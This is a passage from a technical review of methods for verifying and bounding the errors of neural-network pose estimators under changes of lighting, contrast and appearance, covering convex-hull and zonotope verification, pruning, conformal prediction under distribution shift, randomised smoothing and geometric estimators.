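*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results of an annual competition between verifiers. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds, which preserve some of the relationships between terms that simple ranges lose. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results when they run the network, so the outcome of a case very close to the limit can depend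 on the software that runs it.

### Choosing the set of images

The most common choice for X lets every pixel change independently by up to some amount ε. This is a poor model of lighting, because a brighter lamp raises many pixels together. Including a uniform rise of 20 grey levels requires an ε of at least 20. The set then also includes every pattern of specks that changes pixels by up to 20 levels, and some of these patterns may mislead a network that handles real changes of brightness well. Independent noise in a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 degrees of freedom, compared with one for a uniform change in brightness.

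In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues tested both kinds of change on a Boeing network that finds 16 points on a runway. They used 20 images, allowed three hours for each problem and required that no predicted keypoint move at all.

| Change | Range | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
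| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent pixel noise | ±0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent pixel noise | ±0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the wider brightness range is about ±13 of 255 levels. The verifier could prove most of the pictures over this range, but it could not prove any case with independent noise of a quarter of a level. Two pictures failed even when the brightness changed by only an eighth of a level, probably because the rule allows no movement and a tiny change can reverse the order of two neighbouring pixels with nearly equal scores.

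Luo and colleagues replace independent noise with a convex hull of images, which contains all weighted blends of a chosen set:

X = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1

X₀ is the original photograph, and the others are altered versions in which the object has the same pose.

For a uniform change of brightness, two altered images are enough. If I is the original, the blends of I + b and I − b are

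w(I + b) + (1 − w)(I − b) = I + (2w − 1)b

As w goes from 0 to 1, the shift takes every value from −b to b. The same argument works for contrast, where the two images are (1 + c)I and (1 − c)I.

Clipping creates a small exception. Suppose b is 2 and a pixel has the value 254. Raising the brightness by either 1 or 2 gives 255, the maximum. An equal blend of the original and the image brightened by 2 gives 254.5 at that pixel, so the image with a shift of 1 is not in the set.

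Light from separate lamps adds up, so a convex hull can also represent several fixed lamps of varying strength, as long as the camera's response is linear and no pixel reaches its maximum. With two lamps, four images are enough, one for each combination of the highest and lowest strengths. But a hull can't represent a lamp that moves, because blending a picture lit from the left with one lit from the right gives two faint shadows, while a lamp in the middle casts one dark shadow somewhere else.

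Similarly, a proof that covers every blend of two textures may not cover a third. Suppose a surface covers two pixels, with values 0 and 200 in one texture and 100 and 100 in another. The first pixel of any blend is at most 100, so a texture with values 200 and 0 isn't included. A blend of wood and brick looks like a double exposure, not like marble. We could add marble to the textures being blended, but the proof still wouldn't cover a fourth texture that isn't a blend of those three.

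Luo and colleagues also suggest using convex hulls for weather, motion blur and dust on the lens. For these changes, a proof covers only blends of the supplied examples. They acknowledge that the method can't represent object or camera movement.

### Turning pose limits into a classification problem

Verifiers work most easily with classification, where the property to prove is that one output stays larger than all the others. Luo and colleagues convert pose estimation into this form in five steps:

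1. Choose the largest acceptable error for each of the six pose numbers.
2. Use the matrix M from the analysis of PnP to find which keypoint errors δv keep the pose within these limits. With 23 keypoints, the acceptable errors form a polytope, a region with flat sides, in 46 dimensions.
3. Give each keypoint coordinate its own limit dⱼ, so that each keypoint has a box around its true position.
4. Divide each heatmap into blocks the size of the keypoint's box, with the true position at the centre of one block, and average the scores in each block. This operation is called average pooling.
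5. Prove that the block containing the true keypoint has the highest average for every image in the convex hull.

In step 3, all the keypoint errors might push the pose in the same direction. If εᵢ is the limit for pose number i, the separate limits therefore have to satisfy

Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| dⱼ ≤ εᵢ

for all six pose numbers. An optimiser looks for the largest boxes that do. If a keypoint may move 2 pixels in each direction, its blocks measure 5 × 5 pixels, and a 64 × 64 heatmap shrinks from 4,096 pixels to about 170 blocks. Each block then plays the role of a class.

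The proof in step 5 is about block averages, but the real estimator uses the highest score or an average over all positions. Luo and colleagues connect the two by assuming that every heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric about it. Without this assumption, the method can accept a wrong keypoint. Suppose the correct block has scores 5, 5 and 5, and another block has scores 0, 9 and 0. The correct block has the higher average, 5 against 3, but the other block has the highest single score.

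In a test of the symmetry assumption on 3,000 original and 4,000 altered pictures, most heatmaps were close to symmetric. That is good evidence for ordinary pictures, but the proof needs the assumption to hold for every image in the hull. The assumption fails if a highlight or a new pattern creates a second peak, and those are the images for which we most need the guarantee.

The matrix M adds another approximation. In Luo and colleagues' simulation of keypoint errors, 0.1% of the poses exceeded the limits when the rotation limit was 10°. Tightening the constraint on the boxes by a factor of 1.5 reduced this to about 7 in a million. These tests used random corners of a box with 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) corners, so they could easily miss a rare combination of errors that exceeds the limits. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude that a verified pose estimate is robust with high probability,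 which is weaker than a proof.

Separate boxes also exclude most acceptable errors. When Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the 10° limits, only about 3 in 100,000 left every keypoint inside its box.

### Checking the keypoints together

A case with two keypoints shows why separate limits are so restrictive. Take the object from the depth example, 2 metres from the camera, with a keypoint at each end and horizontal errors e₁ and e₂. Suppose we accept a sideways error of 8 mm and a depth error of 4 cm. At this distance, the average of the two errors may be up to 4 pixels and their difference up to 2 pixels:

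|e₁ + e₂|/2 ≤ 4 and |e₂ − e₁| ≤ 2

Equal separate limits can't exceed 1 pixel, because the two ends might move in opposite directions.

Now suppose that brighter light moves both peaks to the right. Let t run from 0 for the darkest image in the set to 1 for the brightest, and let both heatmaps have the same scores:

| Column | Score | t = 0 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
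| 1 to the right | 8 + 8t | 8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 16 |
| 2 to the right | 4 + 16t | 4 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 3 to the right | 24t − 2 | −2 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 22 |

All other columns score lower. As the light gets brighter, both keypoints move from the correct column to the one 3 pixels away. They move together, except that one may be a pixel ahead when two columns tie. The average error is therefore at most 3 pixels and the difference at most 1, so the pose stays within its limits.

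The separate check fails because 3 pixels is more than 1. Choosing different separate limits wouldn't help, because any limits that let each keypoint move by 0 to 3 pixels would also let one keypoint stay still while the other moves by 3, which breaks the depth limit.

Luo and Liu verify joint limits like these directly. They first compute a set that contains all the heatmaps the network could produce for images in the hull. The set is a zonotope, which has the form

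Z = C + α₁G₁ + … + αₘGₘ, with each αₖ between −1 and 1

C is a central set of heatmaps, and each Gₖ is a pattern of changes. The two-keypoint example is a zonotope with one pattern, where t = (1 + α)/2. Each αₖ applies to all the heatmaps at once, so the zonotope can represent keypoints moving together.

The acceptable errors are the whole polytope from step 2, without the division into boxes. Luo and Liu then set up a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The program searches for values of αₖ and one pixel in each heatmap that satisfy two conditions:

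- Each selected pixel scores at least as high as every pixel that could be part of an acceptable answer.
- Taken together, the selected pixels lie outside the polytope.

If the program has no solution, the network is robust for every image in the hull. This is because if any image in the hull produced an unacceptable set of keypoints, its heatmaps would belong to the zonotope, and their highest pixels would be a solution to the program.

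This method works directly with the highest scores, so it doesn't need the assumption about symmetric heatmaps. However, the polytope still comes from the approximate matrix M, so the guarantee for the pose is only approximate, even though the keypoint limits are proven.

The program begins with about 94,000 binary variables, one for each pixel of the 23 heatmaps. Many pixels can never have the highest score, because another pixel's minimum score is above their maximum. In tests with four altered images, removing their variables left an average of 53 when the added objects stood beside the airliner and 818 when they covered part of it.

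### The airliner experiment

Luo and Liu compared the joint and separate checks on 200 pictures of the same airliner, which had 23 keypoints. The network took 64 × 64 pixel images and had about 657,000 weights. They pasted people and vehicles into the pictures to imitate activity at an airport. Each convex hull contained all blends of the original picture and one to four altered versions, so it included partly transparent vehicles but no vehicle in a new position.

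The full limits were 10° around each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres for the position. The verified rate is the share of pictures with a proof, out of those whose unaltered version already met the limits. Luo and Liu also ran the network on 100 random blends from each hull. These are the results with one object beside the airliner:

| Limits | No failure in 100 blends | Joint check | Separate check |
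|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The joint check is a large improvement, but it works well only with loose limits. The full limits allow an error of 20 metres, which is more than a quarter of the length of the Boeing 777-300ER in the 3D model. At one tenth of the full limits (1° and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 metres), the estimates for only 97 of the 200 unaltered pictures were accurate enough to count, and ten of those had a proof.

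Objects that covered part of the airliner made verification harder. At the full limits, the joint check verified 95.4% of pictures with one such object in the hull and 51.6% with four. Luo and Liu think this suggests that the network is more vulnerable to changes on the airliner itself. They may be right, but none of the random blends failed in either case, so looser over-approximations could also explain much of the decline.

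For lighting, they used uniform changes of brightness and contrast. The table gives the verified rates of the joint check:

| Change | Full limits | Half | One fifth | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±0.05% | 99.5% | 100% | 75.3% | 11.3% |
| Contrast ±0.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% | 10.3% |
| Contrast ±1% | 99.5% | 100% | 64.7% | 8.2% |
| Brightness ±1 level | 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% | 10.3% |
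| Brightness ±2 levels | 99.0% | 100% | 63.7% | 7.2% |

The separate check verified 54 to 56% at the full limits and nothing at the smaller ones.

These changes are tiny. The brightness range was ±1 or ±2 out of 255 levels, while halving the light on an object at a fixed camera exposure typically changes a pixel of value 200 by more than 50 levels. In Han and colleagues' darkroom, the brightest lamp setting was 20 times as bright as the dimmest. So the proofs don't cover switching on another lamp, or even noticeably dimming one. Kouvaros and colleagues probably verified a wider range for most of their runway pictures, about ±13 levels, but that is still small compared with ordinary changes in room lighting.

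The verification method is probably the main reason for the low rates at the tightest limits. A contrast change of 0.05% alters a pixel by at most an eighth of a level, which is too little to explain them. With that change, the joint check verified only 11.3% of pictures, while tests on the random blends found no failure in 94.8%.

For such simple changes, we could also run the network on every possible picture. If a camera stores whole grey levels, a uniform shift between −2 and +2 can produce only five versions of a photograph, and a contrast change of up to 1% can produce fewer than a thousand. Verification is more useful when several changes combine and there are too many versions to test.

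Verification also takes longer for larger networks. Luo and colleagues applied the separate check to a network with 12 million weights and inputs of 256 × 256 pixels. The only changes to the pictures were squares of 3 × 3 random pixels, and the pose limits were 1.5 times the full ones. They verified about 94% of the pictures. Each picture took an average of 5 minutes when the squares were beside the airliner and 26 minutes when they covered keypoints.

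### What a failed proof means

If Luo and Liu's program finds a solution, that solution contains heatmaps that would break the limits. But the zonotope is an over-approximation, so there may be no image in the hull that produces these heatmaps. In the |x| example, the verifier likewise allowed for y = 2, a value that no input produces. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether any image in the hull breaks the limits.

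With one object beside the airliner and the tightest limits, the joint check proved 10.3% of the pictures robust, and random blends showed that 11.3% were not. The other 78.4% remained undecided.

We can try to settle an undecided case by looking for a blend that fails, or by splitting the hull into smaller pieces, which usually makes the over-approximation tighter. Splitting is easy for a brightness range, which has only one dimension and may need only ten pieces. A hull of five images generally has four dimensions, so dividing each into ten gives 10,000 pieces.

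A successful proof applies only to one photograph, one set of changes and one trained network. A new photograph of the same airliner needs its own proof, even if the verifier has succeeded on hundreds of others. Retraining the network invalidates the old proofs, and Le and Cao's results on digits suggest that it can change the verified rate a lot without changing the accuracy much.

### Making networks easier to verify

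The |x| example was hard for the verifier because both ReLUs could receive either positive or negative inputs. A ReLU whose input always has the same sign within the set is linear there, so the verifier can treat it exactly. Certified training uses this by favouring networks whose outputs are easy to bound. Another approach is pruning, which removes parts of a network, ideally those that make the bounds loose.

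Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that pruning raised the certified accuracy of image classifiers by up to 8.2% after ordinary training and up to 24.5% after adversarial training, which includes images altered to mislead the network. They attribute the gains to tighter linear bounds and fewer difficult splits.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to aircraft keypoints. During training, they made small changes to brightness and contrast and penalised the network when its internal values changed in response. They also gradually removed groups of units whose responses were the least stable. They then tried to prove that all 24 keypoints would stay within 1 pixel of their original predictions in a 64 × 64 image. The table gives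 the share of test pictures for which they succeeded, using a seven-layer network:

| Network | Brightness ±2 | Brightness ±5 | Contrast ±1% | Contrast ±2% | Contrast ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 98.1% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 95.5% |
| 20% removed at random | 98.1% | 91.6% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| 20% removed by stability | 98.7% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 96.8% |

Choosing which parts of the network to prune by their stability worked better than choosing them at random. The results don't support Hu and colleagues' further claim that pruning consistently improves certification compared with no pruning. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 pictures, so the pruned network in the last row differs from the unpruned one by at most two pictures in any column. Removing 10% of the network gave lower rates than no pruning in every column, and removing 30% never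 gave a higher rate than no pruning.

The benefit for speed was clearer. Pruning a larger network, ResNet-18, made verification much faster, though the pruned network predicted fewer keypoints correctly.

The high percentages also depend on how Hu and colleagues measured movement, which was from the network's own prediction for the original picture. Their proofs are therefore about self-consistency, not accuracy. Luo and Liu measured errors from the true keypoints, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

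### Sets based on physical changes

To cover a moving lamp or camera, the set of images must be defined by physical quantities, such as an angle, instead of by blends of images. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for a camera moving in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. For such a surface, a formula gives each pixel's value from the camera's position and orientation. They compute upper and lower bounds on these values and pass the bounds to a verifier.

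The bounds depend on how quickly a pixel can change. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 at a camera angle of 0° and 110 at 1°, and can't change by more than 30 levels per degree. Between these angles, its value can't exceed

(100 + 110)/2 + 30 × 1/2 = 120

Checking more angles makes the bound tighter. Durand and colleagues report bounds up to 7% tighter and computation up to 89% faster than with an earlier method. They used the method on image classifiers, including one that checks whether a runway is visible.

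*Abstract Rendering* (2025) extends the idea to three-dimensional scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft blobs of colour. It computes a set that contains every image the camera could produce over a continuous range of positions, and can also account for variations in the scene. It was 2 to 14 times as fast as an existing method for scenes made of surface meshes.

Both methods mainly address changes of viewpoint, but the same approach could in principle work for changes of lighting, with a lamp's angle replacing the camera's. Shadows would make this difficult. When the edge of a sharp shadow crosses a pixel, a very small movement of the lamp can turn the pixel from bright to dark. The limit on how quickly the pixel can change would then be very high, so the verifier would have to check many closely spaced lamp angles to get a useful bound.

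## Statistical guarantees and estimators built to be bounded

Verification covers every image in a set, but so far only for very small changes of light. If we can accept a small chance of failure, random sampling can cover much larger changes. Suppose we draw 100 changes of lamp and paint at random, run the estimator on each picture and never see an error above our limit. If a fraction p of all such changes caused a failure, the chance of seeing none in 100 draws would be

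(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If 3% of such changes caused a failure, 100 random draws would include no failures only about 5% of the time. So when 100 draws produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of such changes cause one. Luo and Liu's 100 random blends support this bound for each airliner picture that had no failures. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. We also don't have to choose in advance how large an error counts as a failure. With the same confidence, at most about 3% of changes cause an error larger than the largest of the 100 we measured.

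The result applies only to changes drawn in the same way as the sample. If the sample included only indoor lamps, the result doesn't cover sunlight. Sampling also gives no limit on the worst-case error. If a highlight makes a keypoint jump for one lamp position in a thousand, 100 random draws will miss it about 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a similar argument to put a region around each predicted keypoint in a new picture. With 99 calibration pictures and an allowed error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

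1. Collect 99 pictures that played no part in training and whose true keypoints we know.
2. Give each picture the score maxₖ cₖ‖yₖ − vₖ‖, where vₖ is the predicted position of keypoint k, yₖ is its true position and cₖ is the probability at the heatmap's peak.
3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest T.
4. In a new picture, draw a circle of radius T/cₖ around each predicted keypoint.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than T, in which case every true keypoint lies inside its circle. If T is 0.6, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.2 gets a radius of 3 pixels, and one with a peak probability of 0.05 gets 12. The argument works for any network, but an inaccurate one will need large circles.

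The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Among sets of 99 pictures, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that about half of all calibration sets give less than the intended coverage.

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) introduced this score for keypoints and used the circles to bound the pose error. The method takes ordinary colour images and considers the set of all poses that would project every keypoint into its circle. The true pose is in this set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their circles, so the set also has a 90% chance of containing the true pose.

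To get a single estimate, they pick three keypoints, choose a random point in each keypoint's circle, compute the poses that fit these points and keep those in the set. They repeat this many times and average the poses they kept. The worst-case error is the distance from this average to the farthest pose in the set. Finding that pose exactly is hard, so they solve a simpler problem that gives an upper bound on the error. This takes about 8 seconds.

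The method was calibrated on 200 pictures from LineMOD Occluded and tested on 1,214. For all eight objects, the set contained the true pose in about 90% of pictures when the allowed error rate was 10%, and in about 60% when it was 40%. Most results were within 5 percentage points of the target. The test pictures included the 200 used for calibration, where results match the target almost by construction, so the deviations on new pictures may be slightly larger.

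The limits were often loose at the 10% error rate. Many rotation limits were reasonable, but others reached 180°, which rules out no rotation. At 40%, the limits came much closer to the actual errors. Yang and Pavone's conference slides label the first result "Conservative" and the second "Pretty tight!", but a tight limit is of little use to a robot if the set may miss the true pose in four pictures out of ten. Good coverage also doesn't imply a good estimate. For the egg box, the sets reached the intended coverage, but the average pose was accurate to within 5 pixels in fewer than 0.2% of pictures.

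Some of the looseness comes from the shape of the limit. In the earlier example of an object 10 metres away, a one-pixel mistake causes an error of 1 cm sideways or 50 cm in depth. A spherical limit large enough to cover the depth error also allows 50 cm of sideways error. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, instead fit an ellipsoid, which can be long in depth and narrow across. Their position limits were substantially smaller than those of earlier methods, and their rotation limits were about as good.

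Shaikewitz and colleagues also warn about calibrating each keypoint separately. If ten keypoints each have a 90% chance of lying in their regions, the chance that all ten do is about 35% when the errors are independent, and could be zero in the worst case. They direct this objection at Yang and Pavone, but it doesn't apply to the score above, which covers all the keypoints together by using the worst one in each picture.

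### When the light or paint changes after calibration

The ranking argument requires the calibration pictures and the new picture to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Yang and Pavone justify this by noting that the dataset's creators chose viewpoints by dividing the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and taking at most one picture from each. The assumption fails if the new picture is taken under a different lamp or after an object has been repainted.

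The circles become less reliable when the network stays confident as its errors grow. Suppose a new lamp doubles every keypoint error but leaves the heatmap peaks unchanged. All the scores double, while T and the circles stay the same. The circles now contain the true keypoints only in pictures whose old score was at most T/2, which might be 60% of them. If the peaks had become half as high, the circles would have doubled in size along with the errors.

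*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) measured this effect on SPEED+. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada calibrated Yang and Pavone's method on rendered images and tested it on the Lightbox and Sunlamp photographs, where coverage fell well below the intended level. In up to 43.5% of the test images, the method returned a plausible set of poses that did not contain the true one, so the user did not get the warning that an empty set would have given.

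The remedy was to repaint the rendered calibration images with an image-translation network so that they looked like the photographs, which left the known poses valid. Calibrating on these images, without changing the pose network, reduced the silent failures to at most 3.3% and restored the intended coverage for allowed error rates of 10% and above.

The method needs photographs taken in the new light, though not their poses, and a separate translation network for each kind of light. Its coverage was measured in experiments and isn't guaranteed by a theorem, because repainted images aren't exchangeable with real ones. If the translation network makes the images easier than real photographs, T will be too small. Raising T to restore coverage enlarges every circle and loosens the pose limits.

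If we can photograph the object in each condition and measure its pose, we can calibrate separately for each. This also fixes a problem that can occur even when the lighting doesn't change between calibration and use. If one picture in ten is dim, a method could reach 90% coverage overall by covering every bright picture and no dim ones. But separate calibration takes many pictures. An allowed error rate of 10% needs at least 9 per condition to give a finite region, and 1% needs at least 99.

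Reweighting is an alternative when only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration pictures are bright and 20 are dim, and T covers 78 of the bright ones and 12 of the dim ones, or 90% in all. If half the pictures in deployment are dim, coverage drops to about 79%. Reweighting counts each dim picture 2.5 times and each bright one 0.625 times, so each kind makes up half the total, and then raises T until it covers 90% of the weighted total.

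*KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem behind this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorem assumes that the relation between a picture and its answer is the same in calibration and in use, and that every kind of picture that occurs in use is also possible in calibration. A label glued onto a can 30° from its usual position violates the first assumption, because the same picture now goes with a different pose. Paint that never appeared in calibration violates the second.

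Even when both conditions hold, uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 pictures in the example are equivalent to 64 equally weighted ones. If only one of them were dim, they would be equivalent to about four. Pournaderi proves that a penalty that grows with the shift is unavoidable. In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), which concerns microfluidics, the weighted method gives an infinite interval when too few calibration cases resemble the new one. Such an interval correctly reflects the lack of relevant data, but a robot can't act on it.

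The weights also require an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out. Counting gives that estimate easily when there are two kinds of light, but not when lamps, exposures and surfaces vary continuously. The same paper describes a bound by Barber and colleagues on how much a shift can reduce coverage, based on the distance between the distributions before and after the shift. For a completely new kind of light, that distance is at its maximum and the bound gives no useful limit.

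### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing modifies an estimator so that its output can't respond sharply to a chosen kind of change. The first versions added random pixel noise to a classifier's input. In 2020 Marc Fischer and colleagues extended the method to image transformations such as rotation. The smoothed classifier applies many random rotations to a picture, classifies each version and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a further small rotation can't change the result.

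Poses are continuous, so there are no votes to count. An average is a poor replacement, because a few extreme outputs can move it arbitrarily far. The median works better. Suppose we shift a picture's brightness by a random Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, many times, and take the median of the estimated distances. If the original picture becomes brighter or darker by at most d, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the old estimates:

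Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 20 grey levels and d = 10, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If they are 1.98 and 2.03 metres, the smoothed distance stays in that range for every shift of up to 10 levels. That is a wider range than the ±1 or ±2 levels in Luo and Liu's proofs, and the method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them.

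However, each estimate takes many runs, and because the percentiles come from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It covers self-consistency but not accuracy. The calculation also assumes that two successive shifts equal one larger shift, which fails when pixels reach their maximum value. Rotations have a similar problem because resampling an image twice gives a slightly different result from resampling it once, and Fischer and colleagues had to account for the difference.

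For a pose, we could apply the median to each keypoint coordinate and then find the poses that fit the resulting ranges. The larger obstacle is that smoothing requires applying the random change to the photograph. We can brighten a photograph directly, but simulating a moved lamp requires knowing the scene's shape and materials. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) notes that much recent work on certifying geometric changes, including a smoothing method, still applies one transformation to the whole image.

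### Estimators designed around a bound

Another option is to choose a simple enough target that we can calculate what it should look like from every pose. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, do this for flat objects such as road signs and runway markings. Their geometric generative model draws the target in black and white from any camera pose. Its parameters come from the camera's calibration and the target's dimensions, so it needs no training. They use the drawings to train a pose network and then test the network on a dense grid of poses. Their limit on the error is

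(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same drawing. L₁ limits how fast the drawing changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the drawing. Any untested pose is close to a tested one, so its drawing should be similar to the tested pose's drawing, and its estimate should be similar too.

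| Target | Camera distance | Median error | Largest error on the grid | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | 0.35–1.5 m | 57 mm | 375 mm | 434 mm and 21.8° |
| Runway markings (scale model) | 1.2–4 m | 128 mm | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm and 31.5° |

These limits are too loose for most robots. PnP with RANSAC had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign, but it found an acceptable pose in 84% of cases, and its largest rotation error was 66°. The network always returned a pose, and its rotation error never exceeded 12° on the same test.

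The constants are also a problem. For the sign, Santa Cruz and colleagues use L₁L₂ = 0.165, which means moving the camera by 1 metre can change the estimate by at most 165 mm. But if no estimate is off by more than 375 mm, estimates for two positions 1 metre apart must differ by at least 250 mm, so the true product must be larger. L₁ can't even be finite, because a tiny movement can flip a whole pixel from black to white. The stated limit may still be roughly right, since most of it is the error measured on the grid, but the argument doesn't prove it.

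The method also assumes that the camera's black-and-white picture is nearly the same as the model's. An extension of the formula allows for a fixed number of wrong pixels anywhere in the picture, but Santa Cruz and colleagues state that it does not cover a global change in illumination.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses the same kind of target but no trained pose network. The method divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every possible outcome, to find all the pixels the target could cover from any pose in that box. When a picture arrives, the method discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow down the poses in the remaining boxes.

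In a test on 138 pictures of a road sign from an event camera, the final set contained the true pose every time. After basic noise removal, the set averaged 1.17% of the volume of possible poses and took about 2 seconds to compute. Because that volume covers six dimensions, the range in each one can still be wide. If all six shrank equally, each would span 48% of its original range, or about 48 cm for each position coordinate. If the angles stayed completely undetermined, each position coordinate would span about 23 cm.

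The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible, that noise never removes pixels along its edges, and that at most 1% of pixels are wrong. Ladner and colleagues chose the 1% limit based on experiments. They justify the edge assumption by citing the event camera's sensitivity, but acknowledge that weather can affect visibility and that someone could tamper with the target. If dirt or fresh paint hides a corner of the target, the method may discard the box that contains the true pose.

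Both methods therefore leave the appearance problem to the step B that turns the scene into a black-and-white picture. They assume that B(R(s, a)) is almost the same for every appearance a. This is easier to check than the invariance of a whole pose network, because we can photograph the target under many lamps and count the wrong pixels. But checking it on 100 random lamps still leaves a possible failure rate of up to 3%, and the pose limit is no more certain than that.

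### What a controller needs from a bound

A robot acts on a series of pose estimates, and each action changes what its camera sees next. The controller needs a limit on the error that holds for every state the robot might reach and every estimate along the way. If each set of poses has a 90% chance of containing the true pose and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 sets all contain it is 12%. To keep the chance of any miss across the 20 sets to at most 1% without assuming independence, each set can miss the true pose no more than 0.05% of the time, which requires at least 1,999 calibration images.

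Estornell and colleagues calculate limits of this kind for controllers that go straight from images to actions. They start with a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40° and 45°, and calculate limits on the value of every pixel the camera could record. They pass these through the network to get limits on its actions, and then through the equations of motion to get limits on the next state. They repeat the process for later steps. They tested the method on three standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. For images of 100 × 100 pixels, calculating the pixel limits took between 4 and 26 seconds, depending on the task.

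The limits became looser with every step, which can happen when a verifier treats a gripper's position and its movement as unrelated. Suppose a gripper is up to 20 mm from its target, its estimates are accurate to 3 mm, and it moves by half the estimated distance each time. After one step, it is at most 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5 mm away. The movement itself can also be up to 0.5 × (20 + 3) = 11.5 mm, so the verifier has to allow for 20 + 11.5 = 31.5 mm, as if the gripper might move in the wrong direction. To produce useful limits, a verifier must track how the estimate depends on the true position.

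Estornell and colleagues define image changes to include brightness and contrast, but they apply only spatial changes, so their results assume fixed lighting. Fixed lighting can still cause errors. In the gripper example, if an unchanging lamp shifts every estimate by 3 mm in the same direction, the gripper settles 3 mm from its target.
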